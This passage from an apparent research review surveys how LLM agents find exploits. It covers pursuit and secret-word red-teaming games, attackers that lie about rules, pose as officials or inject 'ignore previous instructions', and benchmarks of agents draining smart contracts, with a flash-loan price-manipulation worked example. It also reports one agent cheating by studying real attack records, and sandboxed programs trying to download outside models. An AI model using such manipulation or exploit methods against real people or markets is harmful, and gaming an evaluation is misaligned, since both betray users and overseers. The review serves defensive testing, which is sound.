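The first test was a pursuit game. The pursuer is faster but turns in a wide circle, while the evader can turn at will. The pursuer has 1,000 steps to catch the evader. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote 250 programs per side for each method. Some programs predicted the opponent's path, others simulated possible futures, and some evaders hid beside imaginary obstacles.

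To measure variety, the researchers placed all the programs on a map with 625 cells. The two methods that rewarded novelty filled significantly more cells than the others. Quality-Diversity Self-Play had the highest combined score for quality and variety, but its lead was statistically significant only for evaders. When the best programs from each method played each other, the differences between methods could have been due to chance. The open-loop baseline also produced a strong pursuer, perhaps because textbooks and public code cover this kind of problem well.

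The map favors the methods that rewarded novelty, because it uses the same embedding model that those methods used to find neighbors. It also measures differences in code, and programs with different code may behave alike. An algorithm's name can be misleading too. One published evader uses Q-learning, but its code gives a higher reward for being closer to the pursuer, which is the opposite of what an evader needs.

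Still, the language model let the search reach much more. When the researchers instead evolved programs by making general random edits to the text, none of the programs ran. About half ran when the random edits were designed by hand for this game, but they filled only one of the 625 cells. Even after 100,000 attempts, the search had filled four cells for pursuers and two for evaders.

The second test was a red-teaming game in which programs tried to make a guarded language model reveal a secret word. The game had seven levels of defense, and the searcher was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three methods that used feedback found attacks on the first six levels. The open-loop baseline beat the first two levels reliably and the next two occasionally, but it never beat the last three. Feedback from real attempts therefore mattered much more here than in the pursuit game. The two tests used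 different searchers, but the pattern suggests that a designer should not rely on just asking a model for a list of exploits.

None of the methods beat the seventh level, which combined the defenses of four earlier levels. The searches had found attacks on each of those defenses, but no single program defeated them all. This is a concern for markets because many exploits combine several channels. A search could find both a profitable position and a way to influence a vote without combining them.

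When the researchers used the search to find defenses, every method, including the open-loop baseline, stopped a set of 18 known attacks within ten attempts. But those attacks could not adapt. The Go experiments showed how much harder it is to resist an attacker who trains against the new defense.

### Programs still act through an interface

A program can carry out any calculation, so the space of possible strategies is enormous. But each program interacts with the game only through an interface, which consists of the inputs it receives and the outputs the simulator accepts. In the rock-paper-scissors test, a program receives both players' last moves and returns "rock", "paper" or "scissors". The 32 predictors and the reasoning about opponents only determine which of those three words it returns.

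In the first SchellingCoin table, a program that controls one voter can return only 0 or 1. If the others vote honestly, then

$$\max_{f}\; u(f, \text{others}) = \max_{a \in \{0,1\}} u(a, \text{others}) = P,$$

where $f$ can be any program at all, so the measured gain is still zero. A program might contain a full description of the P + epsilon attack, but the simulator would ignore it because it has no output for a promise.

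*Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* shows the same limit in a different setting. Its method, Algorithm Space Response Oracles (ASRO), evolves two kinds of program against each other: solvers for problems such as packing items into as few bins as possible, and generators that create problems the current solvers handle badly. On a hard packing test with items arriving from smallest to largest, ASRO's solvers used about 12 percent more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 40 percent more when the same language-model search was trained on a fixed kind of problem. Keeping old programs after each round, rather than discarding them, also improved results on route-planning problems.

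A designer could use a similar loop to develop market rules and exploits against each other. But ASRO's packing programs only score each available bin when an item arrives. The surrounding procedure puts the item in the highest-scoring bin and never moves it again. Solvers cannot wait for more items before placing one, so they cannot discover that waiting would work better. A search for market rules would have the same problem if it could change only a fee or a voting threshold.

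Some interfaces allow a much wider range of strategies. In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), language models write programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. All the programs share one memory, usually of 8,000 cells, and any program can read, run or overwrite any cell. A program can therefore copy itself, search for its rivals or change their code, although the designers listed none of these as moves.

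Programs that were each evolved against a single opponent together defeated or matched 283 of 294 human-written programs, but any one of them defeated only about 28 percent. Evolving each new program against all the previous winners produced more general ones. Someone testing a mechanism may want both specialized and general programs, since a program that beats only one version of the rules has still found an exploit in that version.

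Designers could widen a market simulation in a similar way, by letting participants write and run any smart contract on a simulated blockchain instead of listing every kind of bribe. This single move would cover the P + epsilon promise and many side contracts that nobody has described. The simulated voters would also have to read the contracts and respond to them, because if they ignored every offer, the attack would look ineffective. The simulation would still leave out attacks such as tampering with a weather sensor or threatening a journalist.

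Safety precautions also narrow the interface. In the red-teaming game, some programs tried to download other machine-learning models to help with their attacks. The sandbox, an isolated environment without network access, blocked the downloads, and the search rejected those programs. Dharna and colleagues had good reason to isolate unreviewed code, but a real attacker would have outside tools, so testers need safe substitutes inside the sandbox.

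### What a model may fail to recognize as new

When a language model judges novelty, the distinctions it can make replace the designer's list of features. Dharna and colleagues call their archive "dimensionless" because nobody specifies its features, but they acknowledge that its variety still depends on what the embedding model can represent and what the language model can distinguish.

This can affect the search for exploits at two points. The model may never propose an unfamiliar strategy, or it may propose one and then misclassify it as a familiar one. In the example above, the model might classify the P + epsilon promise as another bribe. The cheaper outright bribe would then replace it, as it did when people chose the features.

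The published experiments do not show how often this happens. The strong open-loop results in the pursuit game suggest that models produce familiar ideas easily, but the red-teaming results show that feedback can lead a model to strategies it does not produce unprompted. In Core War, programs from separate runs became more alike in behavior as the rounds went on. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the game rewarding a general-purpose strategy, much as eyes evolved separately in unrelated animals. The language model's tendencies could also have contributed, since a model wrote the programs in every run.

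Rediscovering a known exploit is weak evidence that a model can find unknown ones. The P + epsilon attack has been public since 2015, so it is probably in a current model's training data. *Code-Space Response Oracles* raises the same issue about rock-paper-scissors strategies, but argues that the model still had to write a new response to a particular mixture of programs. That is a fair point about skill at the game, but combining known ideas to beat a given opponent is easier than finding a kind of attack that nobody has described.

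A better test would use an exploit first published after the model's training cutoff, and an interface that makes the exploit possible without naming it. Testers could also run the search with models from several developers and check whether the archives differ. If the archives contain mostly the same strategies, there may be few others to find, or the models may have learned from mostly the same text.

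## Can language-model adversaries find exploits through conversation?

Adding to a simulator the single move "send a message" gives an attacker more possible actions than anyone could list. The attacker can make promises or threats, lie about the rules or pose as the organizer.

A message can change payoffs only if someone reads it and then acts differently, so the tests in this section use language models as the participants.

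### Searching for profitable things to say

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) had language models play four simple economic games. In the bargaining game, two players have up to ten turns to divide 100 points. On each turn, a player can make or answer an offer and also send a message. If they agree, each player's surplus is their share minus 30, so a player who receives 50 points has a surplus of 20. If they never agree, both get zero.

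One player is the target, whose instructions stay fixed. The other is the attacker, which is always GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from 2025. The researchers search for better instructions for the attacker:

1. Start with ordinary instructions, which describe the game and tell the attacker to maximize its own payoff.
2. Write three variants of each set of instructions.
3. Play several games with each variant against the target, and average the attacker's surplus.
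4. Keep the four variants with the highest averages and return to step 2. Stop after five rounds.

With these settings, the search tries at most 60 variants, with the average surplus as the only feedback. Nobody supplies a list of attacks or decides which messages count as deceptive, so the search can select a tactic the researchers never thought of.

The researchers then ran 20 games with the original attacker and 20 with the best one. The table shows average surpluses in the bargaining game. The last column comes from a later test in which the target's instructions included extra rules.

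| Target | Attacker before search | Attacker after search | Target after search | Target with extra rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

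Before the search, the attackers earned about what an even split would give them. After it, every target lost points on average, although it could have scored zero by refusing to deal. GPT-OSS-120B did worst, accepting 5 points for a deal that lost it 30.

GPT-5.2 lost more than Kimi-K2 did, although it looks like the most robust target in the attacker's column alone. Every deal creates a total surplus of 40, but GPT-5.2's row adds up to only 26, so if both averages cover the same 20 games, 13 ended in a deal and 7 did not. GPT-5.2 lost about 20 points on average in those 13 deals.

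Wang and colleagues present their confidence intervals as intervals for the attacker's gain, but they are centered on the attacker's surplus after the search. For GPT-5.2, the gain is 18.85, which falls outside the stated interval of 25.28 to 52.92. Subtracting the original surplus of 20.25 gives a more sensible interval of about 5 to 33. The true interval is somewhat wider, because this calculation treats the original surplus as exact.

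The intervals for the other three games have the same problem. This table gives the range of average attacker surpluses across the six targets.

| Game | Rules | Before search | After search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | Two bidders value an item at 30, and the higher bidder wins and pays their bid | 4.45 to 14.49 | 16.80 to 29.15 |
| Trade | A buyer who values a service at 80 bargains with a seller whose cost is 40 | 17.85 to 29.10 | 36.75 to 60.26 |
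| Public project | Two people who would each gain 70 from a project must commit 100 between them | 14.50 to 21.00 | 30.00 to 70.00 |

The attacker gained in all 24 combinations of game and target, and every corrected interval lies above zero. The smallest gain was 6 points, against Qwen3-32B in the auction, with an interval that starts at 0.7. The largest was in the public project, where GPT-OSS-120B committed the full 100 in every game for a project worth 70 to it. In the trade game, five of the six targets sold below cost on average.

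The attackers got these results mostly by lying about the rules. One offered the target 5 points out of 100 and claimed a display error had swapped the players' names, so the target would really receive 95. In the auction, an attacker posed as an official and announced that bids above 3 were invalid. In the public project, another claimed that only the first commitment would be recorded reliably, so the target should go first and commit nearly everything.

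Wang and colleagues say that the attackers did not rely mainly on prompt injection (slipping instructions into text that a model reads). But in several of their examples the attacker tells the target to ignore its previous instructions, and their own labels for the tactics include prompt injection in three of the four games. Impersonation and fake deadlines are also old tricks. The search found moves that nobody had listed for it, but there is little evidence that it found a new kind of manipulation.

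To make the targets more robust, the researchers collected the games that went worst for each one. Each target model summarized its mistakes as a short list of rules, which the researchers added to its instructions. Every target then made a profit against the same attacker in the bargaining game, though still less than half of what an even split would give it. In the auction, the attacker no longer won any game with a surplus of 25 or more.

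The attacker could not adapt in this test, but Wang and colleagues mention preliminary results in which most of the improved targets also did well against newly optimized attackers. A minority needed further rounds of attack and defense.

### Thirty thousand tactics from Wikipedia

Searches for prompt injections can lack variety, as the Go adversaries did. In *AutoPI* (2026), a search aimed only at success had a success rate of 45.5 percent, compared with 40.0 percent for one aimed only at exploration, but it found fewer than a third as many distinct vulnerabilities. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that an attacker's range of attacks can also shrink when the defender never changes.

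In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research first generated a wide variety of negotiating tactics without tuning any of them to a target. They gave a language model a description of the game and one Wikipedia article at a time, and the model turned each article into about 12 tactics. The 2,500 articles yielded about 30,000 tactics.

They tested the tactics in a market with one buyer and one seller. The seller has 10 coffee beans and values each at $4. The buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. Any price between $4 and $8 a bean benefits both, and the seller makes a loss below $4. The two agents have five turns to reach a deal.

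One tactic came from an article about activation functions, which are part of a neural network. The buyer claims that its "wallet algorithm" has reached a mathematical limit and cannot pay more than $3 a bean. Another came from an article on Aboriginal Australians, which mentions that rising seas once cut people off from the mainland. The buyer tells the seller that the waters are rising and offers $5 for the beans as a "rescue boat".

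As sellers facing a GPT-5 buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash made a loss in 0.2 percent of games, GPT-5 in 0.5 percent, and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, in 17.1 percent. When GPT-5 played itself 1,000 times without any tactics, neither side made a loss. The tactics therefore probably caused the losses, but they rarely worked against the two stronger models.

These rates are averages over untuned tactics, so they are not comparable with the bargaining results above, which come from the best attacker found for each target. A real attacker could try many tactics and repeat the ones that work. If a few tactics caused most of GPT-5's losses, an attacker who knew them could win far more often than once in 200 games. Huang and colleagues do not break down the losses by tactic.

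The unrelated articles widened the search because they changed what the language model was likely to write. Asked simply for negotiating tactics, it kept producing familiar ones, such as opening with an extreme offer or claiming authority. Giving it a random article each time is like drawing from a mixture:

$$p(\text{tactic}) = \frac{1}{2{,}500} \sum_{a} p(\text{tactic} \mid \text{task}, a)$$

Here $a$ is an article, and $p(\text{tactic} \mid \text{task}, a)$ is the chance that the model writes a given tactic after reading it. A tactic that the model almost never writes otherwise may be quite likely after one particular article. If the model writes the tactic half the time after reading that article, the tactic will appear about 6 times among the 30,000.

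Huang and colleagues measured the variety with Self-BLEU, which is lower when a model's outputs share fewer phrases. It was 0.85 without tactics and 0.47 with them. The conversations with tactics were therefore more varied, but we can't tell whether the unrelated articles were responsible, because the comparison group had no tactics at all. A better comparison would use 30,000 tactics generated without articles, or from articles about negotiation only.

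Differently worded messages can also use the same trick. A buyer who claims to have a saturated wallet algorithm and one who claims their software is capped at $2 are both inventing a technical limit. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes how this affects the training of automated attackers. When the reward depends on how different the text looks, the attacker can earn it by rephrasing one attack or padding it with irrelevant sentences. A designer therefore cannot use Self-BLEU to count how many different exploits a search has found.

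The researchers suspect that the whimsical tactics worked because safety training mostly covers manipulation that works on people. They report that models recognized and resisted familiar tactics. But claims of authority worked very well for Wang and colleagues' attackers, after tuning. Comparing loss rates for equally large sets of familiar and whimsical tactics would help show how much the strangeness matters.

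### Weak participants and flawed mechanisms

These experiments found ways to exploit language models rather than flaws in the rules. If a shopper pays $100 for a $10 note, no change to the market's design will fix the problem. Confusing the two kinds of problem may lead a designer to change rules that work well or to miss a real flaw.

To tell the two apart, keep the rules and replace the target with a careful participant. In the bargaining game, this can be a very short program that ignores all messages and rejects any offer below 30. Since a deal creates a total surplus of 40,

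$$s_{\text{attacker}} = 40 - s_{\text{target}} \le 40 \quad \text{whenever } s_{\text{target}} \ge 0.$$

The attacker earned 65 points against GPT-OSS-120B, so at least 25 points came from the target's own mistake. Preventing that loss doesn't require changing the rules.

The careful program can still do badly. Suppose the attacker makes the last offer and offers the program 31 points. The program accepts because refusing would leave it with no surplus, so it gets a surplus of 1 and the attacker gets 39. If the designer wanted roughly even splits, the mechanism is flawed, because the player with the last offer can take almost all of the surplus.

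One could confirm this by changing the rule while keeping the participant careful. If the game imposed an even split whenever time ran out, the program could refuse anything below 50, and the attacker could earn no more than 20. That would fix the mechanism's flaw, but GPT-OSS-120B might still accept 5 points because the model's own flaw would remain.

Other tests use a careful participant as a baseline. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), where agents bargain on a user's behalf, a simple rule-based agent represented the user faithfully in 92 percent of scenarios, compared with 75 percent for the best language model. The bargaining rules therefore allowed good results in most scenarios where the models failed.

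Testers should also run the target against an ordinary opponent, to check whether it fails even without an attacker. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as buyers. The models gave away nearly all the available surplus to ordinary sellers, and did about as badly against sellers who used manipulative or whimsical tactics. Testers who used only manipulative sellers would have wrongly blamed the manipulation.

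More capable participants sometimes make an exploit worse. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) simulated a market that matches the highest bids from buyers with the lowest offers from sellers. The sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other. Because collusion benefits the sellers at the buyers' expense, giving the sellers better judgment would not stop it. The designer would have to change the rules, for example by restricting messages or making collusion harder to sustain.

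The distinction also depends on the model's role. A forged official notice that fools a language model exploits the mechanism if the model settles the market, but mostly hurts the model's owner if the model is one trader among many.

### Attacks on the rules themselves

In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) tests rules by keeping the agents the same and changing one rule at a time. Three agents decide how much to pay into a shared fund over three rounds. If the fund is below its target after a round, a rule determines whether an agent is eliminated. If it is below the target at the end, all remaining agents are eliminated. Seven language models each played under five rules and with 228 combinations of resources and fund targets.

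Changing only the rule shifted the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. One of the worst rules eliminates the poorest agent. Suppose the agents have 1, 5 and 6 units and the fund needs 10. The two richer agents could fill the fund in the first round, but they can also contribute nothing, wait until the poorest agent is eliminated, and fill it then. Under this rule, the game eliminated a poorest agent 30 to 87 percent of the time.

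No rule was safest for every model. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro, which lost 9 percent of its agents, but the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5, which lost 58 percent. A designer who tests rules with only one model may therefore choose a poor rule for a market where agents run on other models.

With GPT-5.1, Chen also removed the sentence that said who would be eliminated. In one-round games, this cut the poorest agent's elimination rate from 81 to 22 percent. Chen attributes the difference to naming a victim, since the payoffs were identical. But removing the sentence also took away information the agents needed to predict those payoffs, so even a rational agent might have changed its behavior. In three-round games, the rate rose to 65 percent because the agents could work out the rule from who had been eliminated.

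Rules for allocating things such as school places show a similar effect. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that models reported their preferences almost entirely truthfully when participants chose in a random order. The models often misreported their preferences under the Boston mechanism, which favors people who rank an option first and so can give a participant a better place for misreporting their favorite. This difference is good evidence that the rule caused the misreporting.

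If an election is small enough, testers can measure exactly how vulnerable its voting rule is to manipulation. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tries every ballot a voter could cast and lists those that would produce a winner the voter likes better. If the list contains any ballots, the voter can manipulate that election, even if a language model doesn't notice. Testers can then measure a model's skill by comparing its ballot with the list. The researchers designed 600 test elections but have not yet reported results for models. This method would not work for a market with free-form messages, because nobody can try every message.

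Ng and Shen (2026) tested a mechanism against hostile conversation in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. In their simulated market, 18 language-model agents barter goods, and either side of a trade can take the other's goods without delivering its own. If both sides hand the trade to a neutral mediator, neither can cheat. Ng and Shen added up to 16 attackers and rewrote the attackers' instructions six times, learning from each failure.

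The first version backfired, raising the honest agents' total payoff by 14.0 percent compared with simple attackers that always cheated. The last version lowered it by 13.3 percent. Attackers in the last version mentioned a real trade that the victim could check, then added a claim that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best deals for someone else. They also flooded the market with attractive offers they never meant to honor.

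Ng and Shen conclude that attackers can weaken the mediation mechanism but not defeat it. Six versions with one run each are too little evidence for that conclusion, especially since one attack that should have done harm improved the result by 14 percent. The messages also worked mainly by discouraging honest agents from trading with each other. An agent that used the mediator had little reason to fear a rumor about its partner, because the partner could not cheat in that trade. Most of the damage may therefore have come from weak participants. The attackers also aimed to do harm rather than to profit, so the test provides little evidence about how profitable an exploit would be.

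Model adversaries in prediction markets have sometimes had much less freedom. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the adversary is told to work out the true answer and bet against it. It returns a predicted outcome and a confidence level, so it can find only exploits that rely on trading alone.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) searched more broadly for flaws in written rules. They took 32 real sets of rules with loopholes that regulators or companies later closed, removed the fixes and rewarded a language model for scoring highly under the old rules. The model wrote its plans in ordinary language, and nobody told it to look for loopholes. Whenever it found one, the researchers added a rule against it and continued training.

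On average, the plans matched 61 percent of the historical fixes. In one case, a model asked to find a traveler the cheapest flight suggested buying a ticket to a more distant city, getting off at the connection, taking only hand luggage and not linking a frequent-flyer account. The plan matched nine of the ten fixes for the rules in this case, which suggests that a model can combine several loopholes in one strategy.

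However, the model probably knew some of these loopholes from its training data. Sampling many plans from the model without the extra training already matched 54 percent of the fixes. In 20 invented settings with planted loopholes, sampling did better than training, 61 percent to 52 percent. The study gives good evidence that language models can find loopholes in written rules, but mixed evidence that rewarding them for high scores helps them find unfamiliar ones.

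A second language model scored each plan by translating it into actions from a hidden list and working out their consequences. The first model could therefore write plans freely, without seeing the list. But a step that matched nothing on the list could not affect the score, however well it would have worked in reality. When the target is software, testers can avoid this problem by running the real code.

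## What do AI agents find when they attack the real code of a mechanism?

Many prediction and decision markets run on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain. Testers can run the program that enforces such a market's rules, so they do not have to write a model of those rules.

### Testing on a copied blockchain

The code, balances and past transactions of these contracts are public. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, point out that every computer that starts from the same state and processes the same transactions gets the same result. A tester can therefore copy a blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment and run the copy privately, which developers call forking. The copy contains the market, the exchanges and lenders around it, and their balances, but nothing done on it affects real funds.

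In the stress test described at the start, the tester had to supply the payoff function $u$. On a copied blockchain, the contracts compute it:

$$u(\text{transactions}) = \text{attacker's final balance} - \text{attacker's starting balance}$$

The action space also becomes much larger. An attacker can call any public function of any contract, in any order and with any inputs. It can also write new contracts, including the bribing contracts and side contracts described earlier. Nobody could try all the combinations, so what the attacker finds depends on how well it searches.

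### Earlier searches over listed actions

The first programs that searched for exploits in decentralized finance (DeFi) worked from a list of financial actions. DeFi consists of exchanges, lenders and other financial services that run on smart contracts.

A typical DeFi exchange is a pool of two assets. In the most common design, trades keep the product of the two reserves constant, and the ratio of the reserves sets the price (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Price is Only the Symptom*). If a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000, a token costs $1. When a buyer adds $1,000, the pool keeps 500 tokens, because $500 \times 2{,}000 = 1{,}000 \times 1{,}000$. The buyer gets the other 500, and the price rises to $4.

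Now suppose a lending contract accepts the tokens as collateral and lends 75 percent of their value at the pool's price. The buyer can borrow $1,500 against tokens that cost $1,000, never repay the loan, and make a $500 profit. Once the price returns to $1, the lender is left with tokens worth $500.

The attacker does not even need to own the first $1,000. A flash loan provides money that the borrower must repay within the same transaction, and if the borrower fails to repay, the blockchain cancels everything the transaction did. Ignoring fees, an attacker who puts $m$ dollars into the pool earns

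$$\text{profit}(m) = 0.75\,m\left(1 + \frac{m}{1{,}000}\right) - m$$

The first term is the loan, and the second is the money spent on the tokens. Putting in $200 loses $20, and the attack is profitable only above about $333. As with bribing voters, small versions of the exploit look like mistakes because they lose money.

DeFiPoser (2021) described actions such as trades as formulas and searched for profitable sequences and amounts. Clockwork Finance (2021) modeled contracts in a formal language and could find every attack within the model. FlashSyn (2022) looked for flash-loan attacks by trying the listed actions on real contracts, fitting simple formulas to the results, and using those formulas to choose the amounts for a whole sequence. Lanturn (2023) ran the contracts instead of formulas and used machine learning to choose the order and size of the transactions.

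Programs like these are good at finding the right $m$ once someone has listed the purchase and the loan, but they do not read a contract's code to find unlisted functions that behave strangely.

Fuzzers need less guidance because they generate many inputs and watch for any that produce a profit or break something. *EVOPOC* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two fuzzers on 52 past attacks. ItyFuzz reproduced 10 and VERITE reproduced 25. A language model can help by inferring what each function is supposed to do, which makes it easier to spot a function that does something else.

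### SCONE-bench

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in the Anthropic Fellows and MATS research programs, released SCONE-bench, a test built from 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An attempt goes like this:

1. The test copies the blockchain at a chosen point in its history.
2. The agent receives the contract's source code and information such as its balances. It also gets programming tools, a program that finds good trading routes, and a million units of the blockchain's currency.
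3. The agent has an hour to find a flaw and write a script that exploits it. It can test the script on the copy as often as it likes.
4. The attempt succeeds if the script raises the agent's balance by at least 0.1 units. This minimum keeps the agent from passing with tiny profits from price differences between exchanges.

Ten models, each given eight attempts per contract, together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts. Their training data may have included descriptions of many of these attacks, so Xiao and colleagues separately examined the contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of those 34 contracts (56 percent). The exploits were worth up to $4.6 million in simulated money, but two contracts accounted for 92 percent of the total.

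Agents that found the same flaw sometimes took different amounts of money. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 drained every pool that traded the faulty token. A designer who records only whether an exploit worked would miss this difference.

Every contract in SCONE-bench was already known to be exploitable. To see what agents would find in contracts with no known flaws, Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 once each on copies of 2,849 live contracts. They selected these from 9.4 million, keeping recently traded tokens with public source code and at least $1,000 available for trading.

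Both agents found two new flaws. In one contract, a function that was supposed to estimate a holder's reward also credited the caller with tokens every time it ran. Another contract collected trading fees for a beneficiary that the token's creator could choose, but if the creator had not chosen one, anybody could claim the fees. Four days after the agents found this second flaw, a real attacker discovered it independently and took about $1,000.

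GPT-5 cost an average of $1.22 per run, or $3,476 for all the contracts, and the two exploits would have earned $3,694, so an attacker would have made a profit of only $218. The cost per run matters more for defenders, because the designer of a single market could afford to run an agent hundreds of times before launch and again after every change to the code.

### EVMbench and its critics

SCONE-bench counts only completed exploits, so a failure could mean that the agent missed the flaw or that it could not exploit it. EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, tests finding and exploiting flaws separately. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that the benchmark contains 117 serious flaws from 40 audits, most of them public contests in which auditors compete to find problems. In detection tasks, the agent writes a report, and a language model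 checks whether it describes the flaws that the auditors found. In exploitation tasks, the agent has to drain money from the contracts, and in a third set of tasks it has to repair the contracts.

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 percent on exploitation, compared with 33.3 percent for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Detection scores were lower, and the best of the original results was 45.6 percent, according to Peng and colleagues. The exploitation tasks use only a selected part of the collection, so exploitation and detection scores are not directly comparable.

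EVMbench's developers concluded that finding flaws is the main obstacle and that exploiting them is easier. An experiment reported by Peng and colleagues supports this. GPT-5.2's exploitation score rose from 62.5 to 76.4 percent when the agent was told which mechanism was faulty, and to 95.8 percent with further hints.

The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) raised two objections. Most of the audits were public before the models' training data ended, so the models may have memorized some of the answers. The company also found at least four supposedly serious flaws that nobody can exploit. In one, an attacker supposedly cancels the same order twice to get two refunds, but the first cancellation erases the order's owner, and the contract refuses to cancel an order without one. An agent that correctly left this flaw out of its report would lose points.

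OpenZeppelin checked only part of the collection, so there may be more errors. It sells audits and is developing its own AI tools, which gives it an interest in the outcome, but anyone can check the four cases against the code.

OpenAI also acknowledges that EVMbench runs on a clean private blockchain rather than a copy of a real one, and sometimes uses mock contracts in place of those the target would normally interact with. This makes it a weaker test of exploits that depend on the surrounding exchanges and lenders.

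### No exploits in 110 attempts

Peng and colleagues tested more combinations of models and agent software. On EVMbench's own tasks, their best agents scored 47.5 percent at detection, about the same as the original agents, and 61.1 percent at exploitation, somewhat below them. They then collected 22 real attacks that took place after mid-February 2026. These attacks could not have been in the models' training data, because all the models came out by February 19.

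Claude Opus 4.6 detected the flaw in 13 of the 20 incidents for which it had a valid grade, or 65 percent. All or nearly all agents detected six of the flaws, and no agent detected four others. Five agents then tried to exploit each of the 22 contracts, with six hours per attempt, and all 110 attempts failed.

The agents spent most of their time reading code and querying the blockchain. Some gave up after several failed transactions. Others could not combine flash loans, permissions to move tokens and changes to the contracts' state into one profitable attack. Peng and colleagues conclude that exploiting a flaw can be harder than finding it, whereas EVMbench's developers had concluded the opposite.

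This result is hard to reconcile with SCONE-bench, where agents exploited more than half of the contracts they could not have read about. Chance does not plausibly explain the difference, because an agent with a 50 percent chance of exploiting each contract would fail on all 22 only about once in four million tries. Weaker models do not explain it either, because Opus 4.6 failed every time, while its predecessor Opus 4.5 had exploited 13 of the 20 newest contracts in SCONE-bench.

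The two tests did give agents different amounts of help:

| | SCONE-bench | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | A million units of the blockchain's currency | Agents had to obtain the tokens for the attack |
| Information | Code, balances and trading data supplied | Agents had to query the blockchain's state |
| Attempts per agent | Eight, counting the best | Apparently one |
| Time per attempt | One hour | Six hours |

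An agent that starts with a million units rarely needs a flash loan, and arranging flash loans was one of the steps where the other agents failed. Extra attempts also help, since an agent with a 15 percent chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in eight independent attempts 73 percent of the time. But at 15 percent per attempt, 110 single attempts should still have produced about 16 exploits, so the number of attempts cannot explain the whole difference.

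The 22 newer contracts may also have been harder, but they included simple flaws, such as an unchecked multiplication, that nearly every agent detected. The agents failed on those too, which suggests that something about the set-up held them back. Researchers could find out what by running the same agents on the same contracts under both sets of conditions.

Newer models have made the question less important for designers. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) updated SCONE-bench with 12 attacks reported after January 1, 2026, later than the training data of every model they tested. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, again with eight attempts at each. Its exploits were worth $35 million in simulated money, about $15 million more than the next-best model's.

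The improvement extends beyond smart contracts. In Anthropic's test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The research group Epoch AI also judges Mythos Preview to be much better than earlier models at exploiting weaknesses in code. Peng and colleagues' result from March was therefore out of date within about two months. Designers should fix any flaw an agent finds, even if the agent could not exploit it.

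### Coding errors and flaws of economic logic

Both new flaws that Xiao and colleagues' agents found were coding errors, since the contracts did something their developers clearly had not intended. In the lending example, by contrast, the pool and the lender both work as designed, but together they give money away. This flaw of economic logic is closer to the exploits that concern designers of markets and votes.

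Agents can recognize such a flaw and still fail to profit from it. a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* describes a test of GPT-5.4 on 20 past attacks that manipulated a price. The agent at first succeeded in 10 cases, but it had cheated by finding and studying the real attacks in a public record of transactions, which the researchers had let it use to look up source code. After they cut off this access, it succeeded in only 2.

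Even when the agent failed, it had identified the central flaw, but it usually misjudged the profit. In one case, it compared the cost of inflating a price with the amount it could borrow from a single lending market and decided the attack would lose money. The real attacker had borrowed repeatedly and drained several markets. In another, the contract blocked trades that unbalanced its pool by more than about 2 percent. The agent had the right strategy but wrongly concluded it could not earn enough within that limit.

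In these cases the agent acted like someone who tries the lending exploit with $200, loses $20 and concludes that the lender is safe. When the researchers lowered the minimum profit they required from $10,000 to $100, the agent pursued the same strategies for longer and succeeded more often. Testers should therefore ask agents for any profitable deviation, however small, and then look for ways to enlarge it.

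The researchers next gave the agent written guidance on types of attack and how to carry them out, which raised its successes to 14 of 20. They had derived the guidance from the same 20 attacks, so an agent facing an unfamiliar kind of attack would probably benefit less.

Liang and colleagues studied the value of such knowledge in more detail with EvoPoC, a system that guides a language model with a library built from audit reports and past attacks. The library describes what different kinds of contract do, how they fail, and which steps attackers use. EvoPoC combines the relevant entries into a plan, checks whether the code allows each step and whether the plan would make money, and then runs the attack on a copy of the blockchain.

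EvoPoC reproduced 85 of 88 past attacks. This appears to combine the results of several models, since the best single model in the comparison, OpenAI's o3, reproduced 79. Liang and colleagues also removed parts of the library and repeated the test with GPT-5:

| Knowledge in the library | Flaws detected | Attacks reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 82 | 69 |
| Without attackers' steps | 80 | 1 |
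| Attackers' steps only | 17 | 11 |
| None | 16 | 0 |

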